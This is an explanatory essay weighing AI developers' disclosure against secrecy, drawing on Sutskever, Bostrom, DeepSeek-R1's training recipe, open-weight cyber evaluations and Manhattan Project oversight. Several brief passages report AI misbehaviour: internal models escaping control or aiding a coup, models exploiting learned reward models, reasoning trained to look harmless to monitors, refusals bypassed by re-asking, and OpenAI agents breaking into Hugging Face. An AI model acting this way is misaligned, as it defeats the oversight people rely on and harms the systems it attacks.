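# Whether AI developers should disclose more about their methods as AI approaches transformative capability

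## The argument and the view it reverses

Openness in AI development means telling outsiders how a developer made its systems, what they can do, where they have failed and why it considers them safe. People in the field have argued over how much to share since at least 2015, when OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to spread AI technology as broadly as possible. One common view is that developers may share their methods while AI is weak but should stop sharing them as it becomes powerful, because published methods also help rivals and malicious actors. Others argue the reverse, that secrecy does the most damage once AI is powerful, so disclosure matters more then.

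The two sides disagree about what should happen as AI nears transformative capability. AI at that level could do most skilled intellectual work, including AI research, and would have very large effects on society and the balance of power. Nobody knows how close that point is, though AI companies increasingly talk as if it were near. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), industry leaders, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, now speak openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at about the same time that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but people outside the labs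 have little means of checking his claim.

### What a developer has to disclose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge.

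One of the main tools developers then use to refine the model is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics or programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. It improves performance on hard problems, and a person or another program can read it to monitor what the model is doing.

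Anyone who holds a model's finished weights can run and modify it immediately. Training methods are the algorithms, architectures, data recipes and procedures used to produce the weights, and are called algorithmic secrets when a company withholds them. Someone who obtains these methods still needs chips, data and staff to use them. Evidence about a model, such as test results, incident reports and safety cases, need not help anyone build one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

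Much of the secrecy at issue concerns internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a public release or without one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and least about models in internal use. They accept that companies sometimes have to withhold details to protect trade secrets.

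### Sutskever's email

A well-known statement of the open-then-closed view, that developers should share early and close later, is only a few lines long. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is not public wrote to Elon Musk, one of its founders, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes the thread in its compilation of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

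Sutskever was thinking about a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump from modest to overwhelming AI ability. If one occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that has open-sourced everything has made it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore wrote that, as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

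Others at the company had similar plans. Sam Altman had proposed in November 2015 that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman wrote, in a draft answer to a magazine's fact-checker, that OpenAI would give its research away in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

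The public learned of Sutskever's email because Musk sued. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) recounts his complaint that OpenAI had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing emails to show that he had known and agreed. The main text of its post omits the email's takeoff scenario and ends the quotation before a parenthesis that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the next day. In that parenthesis, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" because it would help recruitment. He therefore defended early openness as a way to hire people and later closure as a way to keep AI from the unscrupulous. He did not say who would oversee OpenAI once it stopped sharing its work.

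### Bostrom's analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the question much more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, since a lab can be open about some and closed about others. He used "openness" without qualification to mean the prompt release of code and the free publication of algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were doing much of this at the time.

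Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short term. One lab's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so publication spreads existing techniques at very little cost. The longer-term effect on the pace of research is less clear. A company that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them, but open labs duplicate less of each other's work, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. His best guess was that a lab which chose to be more open would speed AI up a little, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in the near term, with benefits such as safer roads and better healthcare. He was less sure about a general rule requiring every lab to be open.

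He worried about the final stretch before superintelligent AI. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more labs end up close to the front. In a race that close, the leader cannot pause without risking its lead. Suppose making a system controllable takes six months after everything else is finished. A lab that skips this work may overtake one that does it, and the more near-equals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. Safety measures that reduce performance carry the same risk. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, a lab with a big lead might accept that for a while, but a lab with close rivals could not.

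Bostrom granted that openness has a real advantage, because closer competition makes it less likely that one developer can monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Preventing such a monopoly was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. But the advantage depends on what is scarce, and Bostrom explains why with a toy model in one of his notes. In the model, advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all of them with probability *p^k*. For a closed team of *n* people, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q^k*, so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

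With made-up values of *ry* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, the team is about 6.6 times as likely as the loner to find one idea, and about 290 times as likely to find three. If researchers publish everything except the last idea, the team's advantage drops to 6.6. That helps small groups, but if hardware is already plentiful and only the last idea is missing, one of those groups may capture the whole prize. If chips are the bottleneck, openness instead favours whoever already has the money and computing power.

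Bostrom's view on timing was close to Sutskever's. Whatever a lab publishes long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so a lab loses little by being open early, and a project could "start out open and then switch". But he also saw that a developer who can drop the policy at the critical moment hasn't committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment is part of the appeal of openness.

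All of this concerns science and code. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He saw both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but, in one simple model of a race, makes the race worse even when it reveals nothing about design. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) drew a similar line between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). It also suggested that a lab could publish the code that defines what a system optimises for and withhold the code that does the optimising.

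### The reverse argument

In Sutskever's email the dangerous person is an outsider with a lot of hardware. The reverse argument adds the insiders, and asks what happens in a lab that has closed and then succeeds. It has five premises:

1. Secrecy about powerful AI concentrates power in the few people who control it.
2. Secrecy weakens oversight by the public and by governments.
3. Secrecy removes outside scrutiny of a developer's claims that its systems are safe.
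4. Each of these costs grows as AI becomes more capable.
5. Near transformative capability, these costs outgrow the harm that disclosure does through proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who did not have them.

If all five hold, developers should disclose more as they approach that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought openness about AGI was bad for humanity, but he endorsed a version of this conclusion in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

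The premise about power rests on what a company could do with a model that nobody outside has seen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues point out that a company could use such a model to help build its successors. They think it plausible that internal systems run with less oversight and fewer safeguards than public ones, and they warn that these systems may escape control or that a small group may use them to overthrow an elected government. This forecast is open to doubt, and it supports publishing training methods less than it may seem to. Pretraining already takes tens of thousands of chips, so a published method would mostly reach people who cannot use it at full scale, and those who can are already powerful. Disclosing that such a model exists, and what the company is doing with it, would do more to restrain the company.

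*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without government visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. At a minimum, it calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that voters and officials who cannot try the best models have no reason to change their minds about which policies are reasonable, so regulation lags and the eventual release comes as a bigger shock. Again, addressing these problems mostly doesn't require disclosing training methods, since a government can learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to build it.

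The strongest reason to disclose methods is to let outsiders scrutinize safety. Bostrom himself supplied much of the reasoning. He observed that it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, because abilities get more objective feedback, and that outsiders may correct this bias. An exceptionally conscientious lab might do worse by letting in careless outsiders, but he noted that most groups will think they are exceptional. Outsiders may also need to know how a developer trained a model before they can trust the evidence about it. For example, an innocent-looking chain of thought proves little if training rewarded the model for writing that way.

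The fourth premise is hard to dispute. A secret model that can only write mediocre essays gives its owner no power over others, and a mistaken safety case for it does little harm. The fifth premise is contested because the harm from methods spreading also grows with capability. A method that produces an automated AI researcher is as useful to a covert project as to the lab that found it.

### A weaker claim and a stronger one

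The first four premises establish only that disclosure becomes more valuable for oversight as capability rises. The reverse argument requires the stronger claim that this value minus the harm from proliferation rises with capability. People often argue for the weaker claim and then draw the conclusion that only the stronger one would support.

Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. A hypothetical developer can publish either its evidence about risk alone or that evidence together with its training methods. The benefits and harms are measured in the same arbitrary units.

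| What the developer publishes | AI capability | Oversight value | Proliferation harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and training methods | Weak | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Evidence and training methods | Strong | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Evidence and training methods | Near transformative | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Evidence only | Weak | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Evidence only | Strong | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Evidence only | Near transformative | 35 | 5 | +30 |

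When the developer publishes everything, oversight value rises from 2 to 40, so the weaker claim is true. But net value falls from +1 to −30, so the stronger claim is false, and Sutskever's advice to close was right. When the developer publishes only evidence, both claims are true. The same developer, at the same level of capability, should therefore be open about risk without disclosing its methods.

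The difference between the two policies matters more than either total. Near transformative capability, publishing the methods along with the evidence adds 5 units of oversight (from 35 to 40) and 65 units of harm (from 5 to 70). An advocate of publishing methods has to defend that change, and cannot count the 35 units of oversight that the evidence alone would provide.

The harm figure is also open to dispute, because it should count only the spread that publication causes. If rivals have already stolen the methods or worked them out, the figure might be 8 rather than 70. The methods would then add 5 units of oversight and 3 of harm, so publishing them would be right. Much of the disagreement depends on this number. Separately, a policy whose net value rises from −20 to −5 as AI advances is still a bad policy.

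### Who receives the disclosure

The benefits and risks of disclosure also depend on the audience. Anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Vetted researchers can examine a safety case, or the training methods behind it, under a confidentiality agreement, but they are few, and the developer may get to choose them. Telling governments is both valuable and risky because they can act on what they learn. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where to step in. That prospect may worry people concerned about concentrated power. Rivals are sometimes the right audience, most obviously for a safety technique that every lab ought to use.

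Bostrom saw that people would disagree about this on political grounds. Some would rather inform only a small circle of experts and officials, because they fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding. Others think the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a rule that draws on both views. Developers can publish general information about risks, but should first report specific vulnerabilities to those able to fix them. The report acknowledges that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress, but says accountability is more likely when disclosure is public, because journalists, academics and civil society can then apply pressure alongside government. That counts against a system in which companies disclose only to officials.

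Five questions follow for any case of disclosure or secrecy, whether it has happened or somebody proposes it:

1. What did the developer disclose, or what would it disclose?
2. Who received it?
3. What did the disclosure buy in oversight, outside scrutiny or a wider distribution of power?
4. What did it cost in spread, beyond what rivals would have learned anyway?
5. Did it have to include training methods, or would capabilities and evidence about risk have been enough?

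## How a published training method spreads: reasoning models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The argument for keeping methods secret is that a developer can't take back a method after publishing it, and other labs can then use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. This does little harm while AI can only pass exams. But once a method produces systems that can break into networks or do AI research unaided, publishing it lets every group with enough chips build one. The developer who found the method also loses the lead that, as Bostrom argued, would let it pause for safety work.

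The spread of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, tested part of this argument. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and kept its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published how it had trained it. Neither model was close to transformative, so the episode is better evidence of how fast methods spread than of how much harm they cause.

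### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a large improvement on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's existing flagship model, solved 12% of the problems on average. The new model, o1, solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

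OpenAI attributed the gain to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and showed two charts in which accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model and to answer questions. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the problems the model trained on. The o1 system card, a document released with the model to report its safety tests, describes the training just as briefly.

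OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. It listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning text they couldn't see. A rival with enough samples of a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate them without learning how the original was trained to reason, so keeping the algorithm secret doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

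Other labs still learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that it kept working as OpenAI spent more on it. That information was probably very valuable to a lab choosing between research directions.

### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model DeepSeek had already pretrained. The researchers trained R1-Zero from this base using only reinforcement learning.

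DeepSeek's researchers gave the model questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each. A simple program scored every answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against test cases. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided using a second neural network to score these answers because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

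The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the 16 answers with one another. If answer *i* earns a reward *r_i*, its advantage is

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty discourages large departures from an earlier copy of it. PPO, an older algorithm, needs an additional network to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs fewer resources.

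If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The recipe therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time. V3-Base did, and R1-Zero, which was trained from it, began at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. After 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero reached 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

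R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct chains of reasoning, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on all of it. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text.

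R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for the December 2024 version of o1. o1 scored higher on some other tests, including graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%). R1's extra training stages improved general usefulness much more than mathematics, where the plain R1-Zero recipe had already produced nearly all of the gain. The paper showed that the core of the method was short and simple.

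### What it cost, and what it saved others

Guo and colleagues put the training cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for most of that cost, and its training run used 512 chips for a little over eight days.

The figure excludes training the base model, which took far more computing. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations here. If an H800 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 2.3 million chip-hours, roughly 16 times as many as it took to turn the base model into R1. But DeepSeek had released V3 openly, so others could start from it without repeating the pretraining.

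Training smaller models was cheaper still. DeepSeek fine-tuned six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. This process, called distillation, trains one model to imitate another's output, and here it involved no reinforcement learning. On the same assumptions as before, three passes through the examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens, would cost about $3,500 for the 32-billion-parameter model and less than $200 for the smallest. Real projects would cost more, because they waste some runs and use chips less efficiently, but a university group could afford several times these amounts. DeepSeek reported that the distilled models beat the standard versions of the models it had started from.

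Publication sharply cut the cost of making a reasoning model for small groups, though the written recipe was only partly responsible. Distillation works from a finished model's output, so if DeepSeek had released R1's weights but withheld every equation, anyone with a few thousand dollars could still have made a small imitation. The recipe mattered more to groups with a few hundred chips and a good base model, who could now run the training themselves and apply it to problems they chose. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

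### How much time secrecy bought

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1 and about one month after the December version of o1, which R1 roughly matched. The method was also valuable. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Labs have moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so the method can't account for the whole difference. OpenAI still had good reason to keep its method secret, but it could not stop others from finding an equivalent one.

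DeepSeek developed at least part of its method itself, since its researchers had proposed GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. They say they did not deliberately include these answers.

Secrecy may not always be this weak, for two reasons. First, this method was simple. One with many interacting parts, or one that researchers can only discover through experiments on 100,000 chips, might stay secret much longer. Second, the four months began when OpenAI announced what o1 could do. Had it used o1 only internally and said nothing, DeepSeek would have had less reason to hurry and less idea of where to look. News of a capability hints at the method behind it, which is a problem for anyone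 who wants developers to publish capabilities but withhold methods.

### What outsiders learned about safety

DeepSeek's paper also discloses a training choice that matters for oversight. OpenAI argued that it could not train o1's chain of thought to comply with policy, because a developer can monitor a chain of thought for signs of bad intentions only if the model can write it freely. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone but harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning. A chain of thought from R1 that shows no bad intentions is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be without that training.

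Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check on o1, so readers have to rely on the company's account. OpenAI also wrote that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, which may or may not be consistent with leaving the reasoning untouched.

This is a benefit of disclosing training methods, and it partly answers the claim that overseers don't need to know them. But safety researchers needed only one sentence about which rewards applied to the chain of thought, and that sentence would have given a rival almost no help in reaching 79.8% on the AIME. Publishing the full recipe also lets researchers verify the sentence by repeating the training, though inspectors working under a confidentiality agreement could verify it too.

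### The lag in 2026

The gap between secret and public AI is still short. Researchers usually measure it by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking ability specifically in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

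| What the researchers measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, October 2025) | Best available | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI, internal tests) | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
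| Cyber capability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A run of that attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test is a better measure of which models are ahead than of what they could do to a well-protected company.

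Other researchers think the true gap is wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The newsletter Interconnects AI objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simpler set-ups than the coding tools people use. A fair reading of this evidence is that open models lag by four to eight months. None of these studies separates the effect of published methods from that of chips, talent or distillation.

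A four-month delay matters more when the capability is dangerous. Hardly anyone is worse off if a rival's model gets better at school mathematics four months early, but if criminals get, four months early, a system that can break into hospital networks, defenders lose four months of fixing security flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models.

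### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued forcefully for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, three months before o1 was released. He complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have been preparing for the full effort of Chinese intelligence.

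He thought protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, because better models would soon replace GPT-4, and the weights of an AGI did not exist yet. But the labs were already developing the algorithms for AGI, and a spy who stole them in 2024 would still have them when they became decisive. If the labs improved security only in time to protect an AGI's weights, it would be too late to protect the methods.

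The series also explains why he valued a few months so highly. In the summary that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published, he predicts that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. If five orders of magnitude take a decade, a lab whose algorithms are four months behind the leader's needs about 1.5 times as much computing power to match it (10^(1/6)). If they take one year, the lab needs about 46 times as much (10^(5/3)), so a leak that closes the four-month gap would help it as much as multiplying its chips by 46.

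R1 is evidence against part of this, because better security can stop spies but can't stop a competent rival from having the same idea. On the other hand, DeepSeek could catch up quickly because its researchers were about as good as OpenAI's. A lab without automated researchers could not expect to keep pace with one that had them, so secrecy might delay rivals far longer near transformative capability than it did in 2024. This seems to be the hardest to answer of the arguments for the open-then-closed view.

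The drawback is that a developer whose algorithms are worth 46 times its rivals' chips has the kind of power that the reverse argument warns about. Aschenbrenner explains why such a developer would want to keep its methods from a foreign government, but gives no reason to trust the developer with them. Dubach reviews his forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have gone against the security response he predicted from governments.

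### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Aschenbrenner was thinking of states, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more general way to work out whether publishing research will increase or reduce its deliberate misuse.

They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. The same two questions apply to defenders, along with some others. Publication may draw more people into looking for a fix, but that only helps if a fix exists and people can adopt it without great expense.

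R1 fits this scheme well, and shows that the zone depends on what a developer publishes. DeepSeek was above the zone for o1's method, since it could work out an equivalent alone. A lab with 500 chips and good engineers was inside it. A criminal with one rented server was below it, because a paper on GRPO is useless to someone who can't run the training. With downloadable weights, the zone extends much further down, to people who could never have trained a model. Releasing weights therefore increases the danger from the least capable attackers more than publishing methods does. With well-funded rivals that want to build something better than the released model, publishing methods may well be the greater danger.

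Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common argument that their paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They take into account an attacker's own ability to make the discovery, but not the prospect of other researchers publishing it, and they tell authors to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. By this standard, OpenAI could not have justified publishing o1's method on the grounds that DeepSeek was about to publish it, but it could have argued that DeepSeek would gain four months at most.

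Their best example of helpful disclosure is the software flaw, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. By contrast, some viruses have no vaccine, and replacing all the locks in a building that depends on a master key is expensive. They expected AI to benefit less from openness than computer security does, because many harms from AI have no patch.

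Events in 2026 support that caution and extend it to software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Each fix revealed the flaw it repaired. Patching worked as a defence partly because few people could turn a fix into an attack quickly, and a downloadable model removes some of that protection.

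Defenders use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The critic's argument is stronger on Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, because a defence helps only the organisations that manage to install it.

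The framework leaves out much of what matters to the reverse argument. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside accidents with unsafe systems and leave others to weigh the benefit of greater civilian control over science. They say that research can fail their security test and still deserve publication. So even if R1's recipe helped attackers more than defenders, DeepSeek could still have been right to publish it if the benefits to oversight were large enough to outweigh that harm.

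### Restricting access to GPT-6 Astra

A developer can limit access to a model's dangerous capabilities without publishing anything about its training, as OpenAI's handling of a much more capable model shows. On 1 September 2026, the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

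OpenAI said publicly that the model was dangerous and gave a few people access to its dangerous capabilities, but it did not release the weights. Because every copy runs on computers that OpenAI or its partners control, OpenAI can watch for misuse, ban customers and tighten the rules later. An open-weight developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but that asking again a few times got past the refusals.

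These limits apply only to OpenAI's model. A rival with the method and enough chips can build a similar model with no list of approved testers and no refusals. Also withholding the method would slow that rival down, by months if R1 is any guide and perhaps by more if AI is doing the research. The few companies and governments with enough chips are also the most likely to rediscover the method. Everyone else has to wait until one of them releases the weights of such a model. If Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months applied to Astra, that would happen in March or April 2027, although AISI warns that past lags may not predict how soon open models will match the largest recent jumps in cyber capability. OpenAI's restrictions would then no longer keep those capabilities from anyone, and hospitals and software companies would have to rely on whatever repairs they had finished.

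## The Manhattan Project: secrecy from overseers and from rivals

DeepSeek's quick success with R1 shows that secrecy may do little against a capable rival, but not how it affects oversight at home. For evidence on that, both sides cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Supporters of secrecy point out that Germany and Japan never infiltrated it. Opponents, including Kokotajlo, see it as a warning about secret AI projects because Soviet spies knew about the bomb years before most of Congress did.

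| Date | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Soviet intelligence | Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb |
| June 1943 | Senator Harry Truman | A plant in Washington state was secret and important |
| 1944 | Seven or eight members of Congress | The United States was building an atomic bomb |
| February 1945 | A House subcommittee | A secret project had cost $1.2 billion |
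| April 1945 | President Truman | The project's history, status and timetable |
| August 1945 | The public | The bomb existed, and roughly how the project had made it |

### What Congress knew

At first, officials paid for the project with money Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they needed more than they could divert. According to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and other officials met privately with a few congressional leaders and asked them to provide $800 million, hide it and discourage questions. The leaders put the money in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson found no real debate about it in the record of either chamber.

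As a senator, Truman ran a committee that investigated waste in defence spending. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, the site of the future Hanford plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. He learned what the project was for only after Roosevelt's death made him president, and Stimson and Groves did not brief him fully until 13 days later.

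Other members of Congress were harder to put off. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, warned him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites for waste, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being. Engel and a few others eventually toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

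Congress was not completely shut out, but most members who asked questions could ask only about waste. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and according to the Department of Energy (2010), an Allied intelligence mission called ALSOS ended that fear in 1944. Engel could not ask whether this weakened the case for spending more in 1945, because nobody had told him the money was for a bomb.

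### What Soviet intelligence obtained

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet report of discussions about the bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the project. It probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who knew of the discussions. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become rare. He correctly guessed that American physicists had stopped publishing their most sensitive results. Inference (2021) notes that one of these, the discovery of plutonium, did not appear in detail until after the war. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing may give its rivals a similar hint.

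The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who offered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941 and later passed on detailed information about the bomb's design from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, confirmed and added to this information from November 1944, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied more. None of the three knew about the others. Historians have since identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, according to Live Science's *Identity of Fourth Soviet Spy Who Stole US Atomic Bomb Secrets*. During the war, American security officers caught several other people who were passing secrets or suspected of it, but they missed these four.

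The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was almost identical in design to the one the Americans tested in July 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says spying also made the bomb much cheaper, because Soviet scientists could avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans. He says they would eventually have built one without spying.

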